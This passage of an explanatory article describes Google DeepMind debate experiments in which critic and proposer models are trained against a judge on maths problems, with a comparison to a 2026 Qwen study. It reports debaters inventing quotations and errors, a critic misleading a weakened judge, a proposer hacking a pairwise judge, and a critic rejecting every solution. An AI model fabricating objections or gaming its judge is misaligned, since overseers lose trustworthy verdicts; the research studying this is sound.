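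The researchers tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The limits applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still search for a flaw at length in private. All three limits produced similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held. The researchers don't report limits above 150 words, so how long criticisms could get before the judge's verdicts deteriorated is unclear.

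A short criticism was sometimes enough to get an answer rejected. In one debate, the proposer gave a minimum value for an expression involving three positive numbers. The critic pointed out, well within a limit of 100 words, that no three such numbers could produce that value, and the judge rejected the answer. Subtler errors may need more explanation than a strict limit allows. The critic also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether numbers had to be real, which sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

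### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge because that judge was already performing well. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

With the weakened judge, both the verdicts and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. Adding the rebuttal made the proposer almost as accurate as it was with the standard judge and a critic. The weakened judge's verdicts started out worse than the standard judge's but deteriorated at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for the final accuracy than how good it is at the start.

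In the speeches, however, the critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had the rebuttal. The proposer's answers could therefore improve while both sides become less honest in the rest of the debate.

### Instructions that reward overrode

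The critic prompted to be an honest broker became as combative as any other, because the reward favoured rejection. The researchers also prompted the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it followed the instruction, though it sometimes revealed the instruction in its solution. Later in training it ignored the prompt and solved the problems properly, reaching about the usual peak accuracy.

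This happened with and without a critic, so it is mainly evidence about the effect of rewards rather than of debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was the easiest way to win. If fooling the judge had been easier, the same rewards could have trained the proposer to do that instead.

A prompt telling the critic to mislead the weakened judge had a more lasting effect. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, but the proposer still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic. All of these tests used instructions that the model could learn to ignore, and Kenton and colleagues call them mild. A model that had already learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

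### Alternatives that did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred. The proposer hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. One likely reason is that many pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, where the judge can only reward something other than correctness, such as style. If the proposer is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, both answers are right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%, which leaves 42% where the judge can reward correctness. The real share would be even smaller, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

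Making the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps did not help either. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the model put effort into the format instead of the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debates with a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer trained. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The best-of-N experiments on programs, puzzles and proofs seemed to suggest otherwise, since a random critique worked almost as well as the most damaging of ten. Both results could be right, because over a training run a proposer can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and use it on new questions, which best-of-N selection doesn't allow.

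### Paying the critic to convince the judge of the truth

Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict, instead of for a rejection, might make it honest. Kenton and colleagues tested this using an answer key and a fixed proposer. They first rewarded a critic just for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they then rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, it improved only slowly.

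The model was apparently better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than at persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn what worked, or too hard to change. Persuasion may also have been harder because the judge ruled only on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right one. So even after accepting that a step was wrong, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself.

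### Why another critic overwhelmed its judge

In the 2026 experiment where a Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution, proposers also became more accurate, but the judge got worse. Several differences between the two studies might explain this.

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | AIME-style, with plenty of room to improve | Easier set, which the model could already mostly solve |
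| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Private reasoning | No limit for the critic | At most 768 tokens |
| Critic's speeches | One, of up to 150 words | One or two, of up to 768 tokens each |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the problems differed. They think the Qwen model was already so good at its task that the researchers had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. An easy task could also push a critic towards false objections. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only five times, and nearly all the reward a critic could earn comes from objecting to correct solutions, whereas if 70 are correct, the critic has 30 real errors to find.

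The length of the critic's speeches seems at least as important, because Google DeepMind's critic overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. A speech of 768 tokens is roughly 500 to 600 words, several times the longest limit Google DeepMind tested. The Qwen critic also did the most damage in the format that gave it a second speech, where it could approve a solution at first and condemn it at the end, an opportunity Google DeepMind's critic never had.

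Speaking last can't explain the whole difference, since the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's basic format. Researchers could separate the other explanations by repeating the Qwen experiment with a 150-word limit, then giving Google DeepMind's critic a second speech under the same limit.
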